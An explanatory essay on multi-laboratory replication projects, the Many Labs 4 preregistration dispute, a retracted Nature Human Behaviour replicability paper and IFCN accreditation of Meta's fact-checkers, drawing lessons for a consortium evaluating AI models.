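One serious error came from the coordinators, who changed millimolar to micromolar in one step of an MTT protocol, making the concentration a thousand times too low. Two reviewers were supposed to compare each protocol with the original paper, but the error got through. Two of the three laboratories noticed and corrected it. The third did not, and the project excluded its run. If the laboratories had all been running a single shared script, the error could have spoiled all three runs.

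To find departures, the coordinators gave each site a spreadsheet for recording every step, including who did it and when reagents arrived. They compared the completed sheet with the registered protocol, listed the differences and sent questions back to the laboratory. This took a lot of work, but the project didn't have to depend on sites volunteering their mistakes.

The project was less strict about repeats. If a laboratory's results suggested that the method had not worked, it could run the experiment again, and the coordinators compiled general rules for such cases only later. The laboratories did not know the original result, which gave them some protection against bias. But they could probably guess that a published experiment had found a difference, which might have made a null result look more like a technical failure.

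### Who decided which runs counted

After the experiments, a committee for each method judged which runs were valid replications.

| Stage | Runs | Experiments with at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 180 | 60 |
| Completed | 143 | 56 |
| Judged valid | 90 | 45 |

The committees excluded 53 runs. The only reason they gave was departure from the protocol for 18 runs, small samples for nine and poor documentation for six. In another 12, the laboratory had used the wrong experimental unit, for example by treating repeated measurements of the same cells as independent experiments. Two had uninterpretable results, and six had several of these problems. Only nine experiments had all three runs left.

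Excluding flawed runs protects an estimate only if the decision to exclude a run doesn't depend on its result. Suppose three of a project's ten runs succeed and four of the ten are flawed. If flaws are equally common among successes and failures, removing the flawed runs leaves the success rate at about 30% on average. If reviewers know the results and excuse flaws in successful runs, they might remove four failures and report three successes out of six, or 50%.

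The committees were meant to be blind to the results. Three members assessed each run using the registered protocol, the original paper and the list of departures. The whole committee discussed a run if any of the three, or the laboratory itself, thought it invalid or rated the departures above 3. Members stayed out of discussions of their own runs. The laboratories later agreed with every decision to include a run and with 77% of the decisions to exclude one.

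The blinding was incomplete. The coordinators on the committees had already gone through the completed spreadsheets, which contained results, to list the departures. Some evaluators also received spreadsheets, so the results had to be removed first. A few faults, such as a PCR that failed to copy any genetic material, show up only in the results. The first registered analysis plan also didn't include the committee stage. The team added it after results existed but before anyone had analyzed them.

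The project also changed seven validity decisions after the first preprint made the results public. The number of valid runs fell from 97 to 90, so all seven changes appear to have been exclusions. The changes followed the discovery of data errors and may well have been right, but the people making them could no longer be blind to the results.

An AI consortium could run a similar review before it releases any scores, in which reviewers check each site's code, settings and error messages. They should not read the full logs at that stage, because the model's answers would reveal roughly how well it did. The review should come before the scores because a site that gets a surprisingly low score will probably look for a bug in its test code, while a site that gets the expected score may not.

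### What replicated

The team had set five criteria for success in advance.

| Criterion | Experiments that met it |
|---|---|
| The original effect falls within the 95% prediction interval of the replications | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| At least half of the laboratories considered the result replicated | 19 of 45 (42%) |
| The pooled effect falls within the original's 95% confidence interval | 13 of 45 (29%) |
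| At least half of the runs are significant in the original direction | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| The pooled effect is significant in the original direction | 9 of 45 (20%) |

The two highest rates come from the criteria that are easiest to meet. One is whether the original effect falls within the prediction interval, the range in which one more laboratory's result would probably fall. This range widens when the existing laboratories disagree or have noisy data. A wider range includes more original effects, so poor data make replication look more successful. The other criterion is the laboratories' own judgment, and many laboratories counted a result as replicated if it went in the same direction as the original.

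Noise affects the significance criteria in the opposite way, because it makes real effects harder to detect. Measurements varied much more in the replications than in the original papers, especially for PCR, so many experiments had less statistical power than planned. Among the 35 experiments that still had at least 80% power, the share with a significant pooled effect rose to 26%, and the share meeting the prediction-interval criterion fell to 38%. Low power therefore explains only a small part of the failures.

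Effects shrank in 41 of the 45 experiments. The original papers typically reported a difference of 80% between the two groups' averages, compared with 8% in the replications. The ratio between the group averages was 1.71 times as large in the median original as in its replications, which means it dropped by about 42%. The abstract gives the drop as 58%, but that is the share of the original ratio that remained. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the team chose only significant results, which tend to overstate the true effect.

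These rates barely changed when the team included every completed run, even those the committees had excluded, which is the best evidence that imperfect blinding did not bias the main result. The team suggested that some faults, such as departures from protocol, make replication less likely, while others, such as too little biological variation between samples, can make it look more successful. Other choices affected the replication rate more, and it ranged from 0 to 78%, with a median of 25%, across all the combinations of criteria, exclusions and statistical methods that the team tried.

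Laboratories repeating the same experiment often got different results, even though they had no incentive to find any particular result. In Many Labs 2, by contrast, the choice of site made little difference. Still, the Brazilian replications were closer to each other than to the original results, so differences between laboratories cannot explain all the failures to replicate. Selective publication of positive findings probably contributed.

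The cancer project had higher success rates on comparable measures. For originally positive effects, 39% of its replications were significant in the same direction, compared with 20% in Brazil. This gap is weak evidence that Brazilian research is less reliable, because the cancer project used commercial laboratories, consulted the original authors and chose highly cited papers. The projects also counted results differently, as the cancer project's results paper, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, compares 158 separate effects from the 50 completed experiments, while the Brazilian team took one comparison from each paper.

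Researchers predicted the Brazilian results better than traders predicted the Many Labs 5 results. Before the experiments began, 70 volunteers read summaries and estimated each experiment's chance of success. Their estimates were too optimistic overall but had a correlation of 0.46 with the strength of the eventual evidence. A consortium with too few sites could use such forecasts to decide which tests most need repeating.

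### Data errors and the organizers' second thoughts

The coordinators copied the laboratories' data into central files by hand, calculated the results and asked each laboratory to confirm them on a form. Of the 53 laboratories that replied, 36% reported at least one discrepancy. Many other errors, including obvious ones such as reversed group labels, went unnoticed until the project discussed the findings in live meetings after posting the first preprint. The coordinators then checked every file again and corrected the data for 26 of the 143 runs.

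The team told eLife's reviewers that some laboratories had probably treated the form as a "box-ticking exercise". It would have been safer to have each site calculate its result from the central file without seeing the coordinators' answer, and then compare the two.

The organizers told eLife that if they did the project again, they would assign five or six laboratories to each experiment, even if that meant repeating fewer experiments. Half of the planned runs were valid. If each run had an independent one-in-two chance of being valid, an experiment with three sites would get three valid runs one time in eight, while one with six sites would get at least three about two times in three. With six sites each, the same 180 runs would cover 30 experiments, and about 20 of those would have at least three valid runs, compared with the nine that the project got.

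They would also write clearer rules for failed methods and seek more advice on statistics and management at the start. They would have liked closer contact with the laboratories throughout, which would probably have required a smaller and more committed group.

Another change they wanted was to let each laboratory try out its experiment before registering the final protocol. Many laboratories had struggled to specify a method they had never used with those particular cells or animals, and then had to depart from their own protocols. AI evaluators can do this with few resources by having each site run the whole procedure on a model outside the study and fix any problems before registering the protocol.

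## Many Labs 4 and a retracted four-laboratory study: disputes over preregistration

The Brazilian team's late change to its registered plan made little difference to its results. Preregistration caused far more trouble in two joint studies in psychology. In Many Labs 4, the organizers and their critics disagreed about which sites could be counted under the registered plan. In the other study, four laboratories registered their individual experiments but not the analysis supporting the claim in their joint paper's title, and the journal retracted the paper.

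### Testing advice from the original authors

Before Many Labs 5 tried revised protocols, the Many Labs 4 team tested whether the original researchers' advice helps a replication succeed by comparing sites that had this advice with sites that did not. Three team members, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, explained the choice of experiment in a 2019 post for the Center for Open Science. The team wanted a finding that would probably replicate yet might depend on unwritten know-how, and needed experts who would help prepare the materials, but these aims often conflicted.

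Many Labs 4 tested terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from the fear of death partly by holding on to their culture's values. In a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues, Americans who had thought about their own death preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than a control group did. Psychologists call this the mortality salience effect.

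The team recruited 21 sites across the United States and randomly assigned each site to one of two arms. The sites tested participants between September 2016 and May 2017. In-house sites were told which study to repeat but had to design their own version from the published article, without expert help. Author-advised sites all followed the same procedure, which added changes and informal tips from several of the original researchers to the published method.

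Neither arm reproduced the effect, so the main question, whether advice helps to reproduce an effect, went unanswered. The final article reported a pooled effect of g = 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.17. (Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a slight correction for small samples.) Many Labs 5 later tested ten effects instead of one and had much the same difficulty. An AI consortium that wants to know whether a developer's advice raises scores should include some tasks that the model is already known to pass when prompted well.

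The original researchers gave the author-advised arm less support than its name suggests. At least one of them said they would not run the study in the months before and after the 2016 presidential election. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff took steps to address this concern, and made clear that the original researchers had not necessarily endorsed the result of their advice. A consortium that consults developers can avoid later arguments by publishing the developers' objections before testing starts.

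### Which sites counted

The *Many Labs 4* preprint (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) reported 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants, but the journal article (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) reported 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants. Both concluded that the effect had not replicated.

Between the two versions, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (also an author of the 1994 study) published a critique arguing that the project had not followed its own preregistration, which they read as requiring at least 40 participants per condition, or 80 per site. When they kept only the sites that had reached that minimum, they found a significant effect in the original direction.

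Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues (2023) recount this dispute and reanalyze the data in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*. They thought more than one reading of the plan might be valid. A minimum sample size can be an instruction to keep recruiting or a condition for including a site in the analysis, and a plan has to specify which. The difference mattered here because a third of the sites had fewer than 80 participants.

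The statistical case for dropping small sites is weak. As in Many Labs 2, small sites add information to a pooled estimate. Dropping them does no harm on average if the rule was fixed in advance. But if analysts can choose the cutoff after seeing the results, each new subset gives them another opportunity to find a significant effect by chance. The critics' main analyses used only author-advised sites with enough participants, which left at most 699 people. An estimate from 699 of the project's 2,225 usable participants correlates at only about √(699/2,225) = 0.56 with the estimate from all of them, so the two can easily differ by chance.

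The organizers' final article had exclusion rules of its own. It left out people whom some in-house sites had tested before February 15, 2017, the date of the preregistration, and then left out sites with 60 or fewer participants. The counts in the reanalysis show what each rule removed:

| Step | Participants | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| All usable data | 2,225 | 21 |
| After removing people tested before the registration date | 1,659 | 20 |
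| After also removing sites with 60 or fewer participants | 1,544 | 17 |

The first rule removed 566 people, all but one from the in-house arm, which lost about 40% of its participants. The rule is defensible because a plan cannot be registered in advance for data that already exist, but Hoogeveen and colleagues considered the exclusion wasteful and unnecessary. The team could have avoided the choice by registering the plan about five months earlier, before the first site started.

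### Seventy-two combinations of exclusion rules

Hoogeveen and colleagues did not try to decide who was right. They ran a multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis under every combination of defensible choices and report all the results. They had posted a first version, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), within months of the preprint, and expanded it after the final article introduced new rules. The later version covers five choices:

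| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which participants count | Everyone with usable data; only white, US-born people; only those who also identify strongly with American culture |
| Minimum size of a site | None; more than 60; more than 80 |
| Which arms count | Both; author-advised only |
| When the data were collected | Any time; only after registration |
| Where the participant rules apply | Author-advised sites only; all sites |

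The original researchers had suggested the narrower participant groups because they expected the effect to be clearest in those groups. The options give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations, but some select the same people, so there are only 45 distinct datasets.

For each dataset, the team calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A Bayes factor of 10 for no effect means the data are ten times as probable if there is no effect as under the rival hypothesis. A Bayes factor can distinguish evidence against an effect from a lack of evidence, which a non-significant result cannot do. The Bayes factors in the table compare no effect with an effect of the same size at every site.

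| Exclusion rules | Participants | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final article, all participants | 1,544 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.4 for no effect |
| Critics, all participants | 699 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.2 for no effect |
| Critics, narrowest group | 225 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 1.3 for an effect |
| Reanalysis, all participants | 2,211 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.3 for no effect |
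| Reanalysis, narrowest group | 272 | 0.05 (−0.22 to 0.32) | 2.8 for no effect |

Even under the critics' own rules, the data are too limited to support a firm conclusion either way. The estimate rises as the group narrows, but the interval widens and always includes zero. The estimate in the first row differs from the pooled effect of 0.07 in the final article, although both use data from nearly the same people. The article used a conventional meta-analysis and the reanalysis used a hierarchical model, so the choice of statistical method changed the estimate about as much as some of the disputed exclusions did.

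In 43 of the 45 datasets, the evidence favored no effect. In the other two, which each used less than half of the data, it favored an effect by factors of only 1.5 and 1.7. None of the 45 gave evidence that the effect differed between sites.

The datasets behind the 43 results overlap heavily, so the results are not independent of one another. The reanalysis is persuasive because the evidence against the effect was strongest when the datasets included many people and sites. If noise had been hiding a real effect, adding data should have made the effect clearer.

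A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the analyst expects. The team's main analysis assumed a small to medium effect of around 0.4. The team also tried four other assumptions, including one of small effects, and 12 of the resulting 180 analyses favoured an effect. The project therefore gives good evidence against an effect of the size the team expected, but a very small one remains possible.

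Hoogeveen and colleagues also preregistered their reanalysis and departed from the plan. They had intended to use only the broadest participant group but later added the narrower ones and two further choices. They disclosed these changes, which matter less in a multiverse analysis than elsewhere because the new results appear next to the old ones. But an analyst could still make a solid result look fragile by adding many small subsets, so a consortium planning such an analysis should list the options before it has scores.

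### A related finding that did replicate

Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested an earlier step in terror management theory at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. Participants wrote about their own death or about dental pain. Some then completed word fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffin" or "coffee", while others made words from a set of letters. Participants who had written about death produced more death-related words, especially when they did the word task immediately.

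This result does not support the finding that Many Labs 4 failed to reproduce, which was that writing about death strengthens people's preference for a pro-American essay. It is much less surprising that writing about death brings death-related words to mind. The effect of delay also goes against the theory as most of its supporters understand it, since they expected a delay to make death-related thoughts more accessible.

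The team's handling of its sample is more useful to a consortium. Before collecting data, it simulated the study and concluded that it needed at least 13 sites with 100 participants each, after exclusions, for a 95% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Exclusions removed roughly a quarter of the 4,641 people tested, leaving about 3,400. The date rule removed about the same share from Many Labs 4. But Rife and colleagues had software exclude people automatically, for instance if they already knew the theory or finished in under five minutes, so no one had to decide case by case while able to see the results.

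### Different analysts, same data

A multiverse analysis shows how results vary across choices that one team considers defensible, while many-analyst studies show which choices different experts make. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players.

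The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so by the lowest estimate dark-skinned players were slightly less likely to receive a red card, and by the highest their odds were nearly three times as high. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not. The teams used different statistical models and adjusted for different variables, such as a player's position or league. They all had the same data, so a larger dataset would not have removed the disagreement over method.

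The definition of success matters just as much when researchers summarize many replications, as it did in the Brazilian project. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied 13 definitions of a successful replication to one large project, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

If an AI consortium has a second site recalculate its results from the logs, the same step can also test its written plan. The second site should work from the plan without seeing the first site's code. If the answers differ and neither site has made a mistake, the plan didn't fully specify the analysis.

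### Four laboratories and 16 new findings

In November 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable", by John Protzko and colleagues. Its authors included Nosek, by then head of the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, a member of a group known for exposing flawed research. Both had long argued for preregistration.

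Four laboratories took part over about five years. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2023), which reproduces parts of the manuscript, describes the procedure. Each laboratory ran pilot studies in its usual way, chose four apparent discoveries, and ran a confirmatory test of each one with about 1,500 people. Whatever the outcome, all four laboratories then repeated the experiment, each with about 1,500 people. They worked from written instructions and limited their contact with the discovering laboratory. This produced 16 confirmatory tests and 64 replications, 16 of which were run by the discovering laboratory.

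The design was strong in many ways. The samples were large, the sites recruited people through different providers, and no laboratory could leave out a discovery that failed its confirmatory test. Thirteen of the 16 confirmatory tests were significant.

The paper reported that 86% of the replication attempts succeeded. According to the Center for Open Science, effects in replications by other laboratories were on average 97% as large as in the confirmatory tests, compared with about 50% in earlier projects. In its announcement, the center presented the result as evidence that low replicability is not inevitable and that practices such as preregistration and large samples are associated with better results.

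The comparison between 97% and 50% was misleading. Earlier projects mostly repeated published, significant findings, so their effects were bound to shrink somewhat. The new project replicated its confirmatory tests whatever their results, so there was no reason to expect smaller effects in the replications. The psychologist Malte Elson made this point when he reviewed the paper for the journal, before it was accepted. He noted that any shrinkage would be expected between the pilot studies and everything that followed, and that the main paper left out the pilot results.

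Elson also suggested that these laboratories might be better than average at finding real effects. The authors replied that their own published findings had sometimes failed to replicate, and that other laboratories could adopt the same habits. To show that the new findings were not obvious, they had asked 1,180 people to predict the results of the new experiments and of earlier ones that had replicated less often. About 41% of the predictions were correct for each set. This is fair evidence that the new findings were not obvious to outsiders, but it does little to show whether the researchers were unusually good at choosing which pilot results to pursue.

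### The missing registration

The paper stated that all its tests, replications and analyses were preregistered, both for the individual studies and for the project as a whole. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024) found that this was not true of the replicability analyses, which the claim in the paper's title depended on.

The team originally set out to test a "decline effect", proposed by one author, in which studying a phenomenon scientifically could itself make it weaker in later studies. They had preregistered this hypothesis, but the data did not support it. The published article put most of the results on this effect in its supplement and concentrated on replicability.

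In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023) searched the project's public files for the missing plan. Hullman found two analysis plans, from 2018 and 2019, but neither appeared to describe the main analysis. The team added the code and results for that analysis about a year after the second plan.

Because the definition was not registered, critics could not tell whether the authors chose their measure of replicability before or after seeing the data. Hullman lists three ways Bak-Coleman and Devezer say the measure departed from earlier definitions. A replication counted as a success if it was significant in the predicted direction, whether or not it agreed with the confirmatory test. The replication rate included laboratories' replications of their own findings. It also mixed repeated attempts at one finding with attempts at different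 findings.

The first of these choices affected 12 of the 64 replications, because three confirmatory tests were not significant and four laboratories repeated each one. A replication of these tests counted as a success if it was significant, even though it contradicted the confirmatory test, and as a failure if it was not, even though the two results agreed. The choice could have raised or lowered the reported rate, so when it was made matters more than which definition is better.

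Counting repeated attempts instead of separate findings can also change the headline replication rate. If 12 of 16 findings replicated in all four laboratories, two in three laboratories, one in a single laboratory and one in none, 55 of the 64 attempts (86%) would have succeeded, but only 75% of the findings would have replicated everywhere. The attempts are also not independent, because attempts at a true finding tend to succeed together. With 64 independent attempts, the standard error of an 86% rate would be 4.3 percentage points. If all four attempts at each finding always had the same outcome, it would be 8.7 points, the same as for 16 independent attempts.

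The critics also argued, in an early version of their critique quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), that an observational study could not show that rigorous practices had caused the high replication rate. All four laboratories were supposed to use the practices throughout, so there was no comparison group. Many Labs 5, in contrast, compared two protocols for each study. Protzko and colleagues acknowledged in the manuscript that future studies could vary the practices to learn which mattered, but their abstract still said that the results justified confidence in such methods.

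### The retraction and the authors' reply

The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. Jessica Hullman, in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the reasons in the retraction notice. The paper had misstated what the study was designed to test and claimed that measures and analyses were preregistered when they were not. The authors had also chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had reported the data and analyses incompletely.

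By then Hullman had criticized the paper in public and then served as a reviewer in the investigation, and so was not a neutral observer. But others can check the problem Hullman describes in the project's own documents. According to the paper, the laboratories had to preregister their pilot studies. Hullman could find only a handful of those registrations, and an earlier draft described registration as optional for each laboratory. If the pilots were loosely run, the 16 findings may have replicated because the laboratories picked promising ones, or because they knew that others would repeat the work.

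*Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (Hill, 2024) quotes a statement in which the retracted study's authors wrote, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors". They accepted that they had wrongly described the analyses as preregistered, but disputed the journal's other concerns. One of the critics objected in the comments on Hullman's post that calling the matter an embarrassing mistake left out the change of purpose and the results that the paper had moved to its supplement. The critic also described the journal's invitation to submit again differently from the authors, saying that the editors had left room for a new paper, probably about the decline effect, but had not asked for a revision of the old one.

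Some commenters thought the journal had treated the paper harshly. One pointed out that journals would have to retract a vast number of papers if they applied the same standard to all. Another was uncomfortable that the journal had accepted the paper after reviewers raised many of the same issues, then cited those issues as grounds for retraction. Hullman replied that it was fair to single the authors out because they had known about some of the central problems for years.

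The second complaint seems right about the journal, but it does not help the paper. The false statement about preregistration gave readers an unwarranted reason to trust the headline figure. The authors could have presented the decline effect as the registered question and the same 86% as an exploratory result, and the individual experiments would have been just as informative. The retraction does not show that any of the 16 findings is false.

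It is harder to explain how the claim got past 17 authors, several of them experts on preregistration, as well as reviewers and editors. Hullman suggested that the authors' reputation may have made reviewers less inclined to look for the plan. The diffuse responsibility that the Accelerator's founders had feared may also have contributed. A consortium of well-known institutes would face the same risk, and its readers might be even less likely to check.

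### Registering the joint claim

A consortium should register three decisions that its sites' individual plans will not cover: how it will decide which sites to exclude, what pooled claim it will make, and what it will do if a site falls short of its plan. Suppose a developer says that its model refuses at least 95% of dangerous requests, and eight sites test the claim and measure refusal rates of 99, 98, 98, 97, 97, 96, 92 and 91%. The two sites with the lowest rates also completed fewer items than planned.

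| Rule for the pooled claim | All eight sites | Without the two small sites |
|---|---|---|
| The average is at least 95% | Met (96.0%) | Met (97.5%) |
| Every site reaches 95% | Not met | Met |

A supporter of the developer could report that every site with enough data had confirmed the claim, while a critic could report that a quarter of the sites had refuted it. Both statements would be accurate, and a plan that said only "each site will test at least 150 items" would allow either.

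The plan should therefore state whether 150 is a target or a condition for inclusion, and whether it counts items before or after faulty ones are removed. If a site falls short, the simplest rule is to keep its data, let its smaller sample carry less weight in the analysis, and also report the result without it. A consortium can instead extend the deadline or bring in a reserve site, as long as it sets the limits in advance. If a site used the wrong model version, people who have not seen the scores should decide whether to exclude it.

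The registration also has to define the headline result in enough detail for an outsider to calculate it, including whether the developer's own run counts, whether two tests by the same site count once or twice, and how the analysis treats items that several sites share. No site should collect data that will count until the plan is public, or at least locked and dated by an outside body, though earlier runs can serve as pilots.

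Plans will still need changes, and Many Labs 2 showed that a team can change its analysis openly by publishing the old and new results together. The consortium should keep a dated list of such changes and label any later analysis as exploratory. Before publication, a named person outside the lead team should find the passage in the registered plan that supports each claim that an analysis was preregistered. For Protzko and colleagues' paper, this check would have meant opening one link and looking for a definition of replicability.

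## The International Fact-Checking Network and Meta: accreditation, complaints and a dominant funder

The retracted four-laboratory study came from well-known researchers, which may be why so few people looked for the missing registration. Fact-checkers have tried to give the public a firmer basis for trust than reputation. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) certifies organizations that check public claims, after an outside assessor reviews how each one works. Members share a code of conduct but mostly choose and judge claims on their own, so the network is closer to an accreditation body than to the consortium behind Many Labs. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, used the certificate to decide which fact-checkers it could pay, and was for years their largest source of income.

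### The code and the people who enforce it

The International Fact-Checking Network grew out of a meeting of about 50 people in London in 2014, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's annual count of fact-checkers (Ryan, *2026 census*, 2026). The Poynter Institute, a US journalism nonprofit, launched the network the following year. When the network published its Code of Principles in September 2016, 35 organizations from 27 countries signed it (Full Fact, *International Factchecking Network Code of Principles*). By 2025 the code had more than 170 signatories in over 80 countries (Poynter, *2025-2026 Impact Report*, 2026).

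Signatories to the *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers' code of principles* make five commitments. They promise to apply the same standard to every claim without concentrating on one side, name their sources, disclose who funds them, explain their methods and correct their errors openly. They must also ensure that funders have no influence over their conclusions.

Members voted for a stricter version of the code in late 2019. Poynter announced that new applicants would need to have published about one fact-check a week for six months, or for a year in countries that already had five signatories. Members would have to consult several sources on contested evidence, and assessors would review a random sample of published checks. The revised code did not require equal numbers of checks on each side of politics. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who led the revision, argued that rival parties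 rarely make the same number of claims worth checking, so equal counts would create a false balance.

An outside assessor, usually a journalist or academic who knows the country, reviews each application before the advisory board decides whether to approve it. Certification lasts a year, though organizations that have renewed five times now go two years between reviews, according to *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*. IFCN's *RMIT FactLab* (2023), the public record of one Australian member, names the same person as the only assessor for both applications listed. If applications usually have only one assessor, nobody can calculate how often two assessors would reach the same decision, which a consortium would want to know about its own raters.

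The network also has a conflict of interest, because Poynter both runs it and owns PolitiFact, one of the organizations it accredits. The network's director and staff are Poynter employees, and the advisory board "has a consultative role", according to IFCN's *International Fact-Checking Network Transparency Statement*. PolitiFact was among the first signatories and had Meta as a client. Outside assessors reduce the conflict but do not remove it.

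IFCN's *Complaints Policy* sets out five possible responses to a breach of the code:

| What the network concludes | What it does |
|---|---|
| The breach is real but minor, and the member misread the code | Discusses it directly with the member |
| The breach is serious enough to need correction | Publishes a statement with the agreed steps |
| The breach is serious and will take time to fix | May suspend the member in the meantime |
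| There may be a serious breach, but the two sides cannot agree on a response | May suspend the member while it investigates |
| The breach is very serious, the member hid required information, and no remedy can be agreed | May withdraw certification, with no new application for two years |

Under this policy, the network refers complaints about individual fact-checks to the member concerned and to any press regulator the member answers to, and does not rule on them itself. A publisher who disputes a verdict therefore has to persuade the organization that issued it.

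### How Meta used the certificate

Facebook (now Meta) began its fact-checking program in December 2016 and accepted only organizations that had signed the code. IFCN's *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers' code of principles* (2021) says the network introduced its application and vetting process the next month, partly in response. It also warns that certification covers the five principles at the date of application and that "no further endorsement of their work should be presumed".

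The fact-checkers chose which posts to review, partly from a list Facebook compiled from user reports and other signals. In the program's later years, they could rate a post false, altered, partly false, missing context, satire or true. Meta then decided whether to add a warning label, show the post to fewer people, or limit the reach of pages that repeatedly shared false material. The fact-checkers could not remove anything, as News Of The Area noted in its report on the Australian dispute. The program exempted politicians' own statements, which excluded some of the platform's most influential speakers.

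Meta's fact-checking program had more than 80 partners working in over 60 languages when it added Australia's RMIT FactLab, according to RMIT University's *RMIT FactLab partners with Meta to address the spread of viral misinformation*. Meta said in April 2022 that it had contributed more than $100 million to fact-checking since 2016, according to Fox News' *Meta fact-checkers set to lose revenue, may shut down after Zuckerberg's pivot*.

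### Live Action's complaint against Science Feedback

Lila Rose, president of the US anti-abortion group Live Action, claimed in a Facebook video that abortion is never medically necessary. In August 2019 Health Feedback, a project of the French nonprofit Science Feedback, rated the claim inaccurate. According to InfluenceWatch, a site run by a conservative think tank, Facebook told Live Action that its page would reach fewer people because it had repeatedly shared false news.

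Two doctors who had reviewed the evidence for the fact-check held positions in advocacy organizations, and Health Feedback had not told its readers this. Four US senators wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to complain. On the day of the letter, Health Feedback added a third reviewer, whom Live Action also described as an abortion advocate. Facebook removed the fact-check after the complaints.

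The network opened a public inquiry. It sent Science Feedback a questionnaire and appointed an independent assessor, Sarphan Uzunoglu, a journalism academic in Lebanon who had taken no public position on abortion. Uzunoglu examined the disputed fact-check and the ten most recent ones. Poynter published the outcome on September 27 in *IFCN concludes its investigation into Science Feedback complaint* (2019). The network found that the verdict was accurate and that Health Feedback had chosen the claim without bias, but that Health Feedback's failure to disclose the reviewers' ties fell short of the code. It told Science Feedback about this failure and announced no suspension.

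The network was right to treat accuracy and disclosure as separate questions, because a reviewer with an undisclosed interest can still be correct. Its finding on accuracy is weaker, because a journalism academic had assessed a medical conclusion. The network had also endorsed the verdict, even though under its own policy it is not an appeals body. In a statement quoted by Fox News, Rose replied that Facebook had overridden the judgment of thousands of obstetricians. A reader commenting on Poynter's site objected more specifically that Health Feedback had defined abortion as ending a pregnancy, while many opponents of abortion use the word only for an act intended to kill the fetus, not for an early delivery that it does not survive. The two sides could therefore agree on every medical fact and still disagree about Rose's sentence. The network did not discuss the definition in its published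 findings.

The review of ten earlier checks was also too small to establish much. If one in five of an organization's fact-checks were biased, a random sample of ten would miss all the biased ones about 11% of the time. Reviewing published checks also reveals nothing about the claims an organization chose to ignore.

Facebook's leadership may have reached a different conclusion from the network. Live Action (2019) reported that Zuckerberg told one of the senators, Josh Hawley, that the fact-check was "clearly biased". This is the complainant's account of a private conversation, but if it is accurate, the company that paid for the check rejected it while the accreditor was still investigating.

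### RMIT FactLab and the lapsed certificate

RMIT FactLab, a research unit at a Melbourne university, checked posts for Meta in the months before Australia's referendum of October 14, 2023, on whether to create an Indigenous advisory body known as the Voice. The Sky News Australia host Peta Credlin and others claimed that the Uluru Statement from the Heart, the document behind the proposal, was 26 pages long. FactLab rated the claim false. The dispute was partly about definitions, because critics counted background notes that FactLab regarded as separate from the one-page statement.

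FactLab's certification had expired on December 2, 2022. Elsworth (2023) reported in *The Australian*, which has the same owner as Sky News Australia, that FactLab had since published at least five fact-checks of Sky's content, four of them about the referendum. FactLab's agreement with Meta required a valid certificate, and Meta suspended the partnership on August 29, 2023, almost nine months after the lapse. *Meta suspends fact-checker ahead of Voice referendum* (Morgan, 2023) reports that Meta also cited the approaching vote and allegations of bias. Sky had also complained to the network. Crikey reported that Meta said it would reconsider FactLab's role once the network had decided on the certificate.

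The network certified FactLab again on November 3, twenty days after the referendum, so FactLab was outside the program for the last six and a half weeks of the campaign. Neither the lapse nor the renewal shows whether its disputed verdicts were right. Anyone could have checked that the certificate had expired, but nobody acted on it for months, until a politically powerful complainant raised it.

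Responsibility for the consequences was also unclear, because FactLab had issued the verdict, Meta had limited the video's reach and the network had set the standard. Sky demanded that RMIT retract the verdicts and repay lost revenue. RMIT's lawyers replied that Sky had accepted Meta's terms when it opened a Facebook page and should take legal action against Meta, according to James Paterson's *Checking the facts on the checker*, an article on the website of a senator who had campaigned against FactLab.

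A consortium can avoid much of this by agreeing on a rule in advance. The rule could require a site to stop issuing verdicts on the day its accreditation expires, and another site could recheck anything it had published since the lapse.

### Evidence on political bias

Critics took both cases as evidence that the fact-checkers leaned left. In Australia, Times Higher Education's *Fact-checker suspension 'reflects mistrust' of universities* (2023) linked the distrust of FactLab to universities' public support for a "yes" vote. Critics could also question the network itself, whose transparency statement says that it takes no side in policy debates except on access to information and fact-checking. In April 2025 an IFCN newsletter carried an article by the network's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, which argued that President Trump and his supporters wanted lies to spread unchallenged. Holan was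 defending fact-checking, which the statement allows, but the article gave Trump supporters reason to doubt the network's neutrality.

The fact-checkers answered that their critics wanted to avoid being held to account. Holan told the network's 2026 conference that members had faced accusations of bias "even when we made every effort to be fair" (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, PolitiFact). They also rejected the charge of censorship. In a statement published by Poynter (2024), 130 organizations argued that censorship removes information whereas fact-checking adds it. That is a fair description of the fact-checkers' own work, but it omits that Meta used their ratings to show some posts to fewer people.

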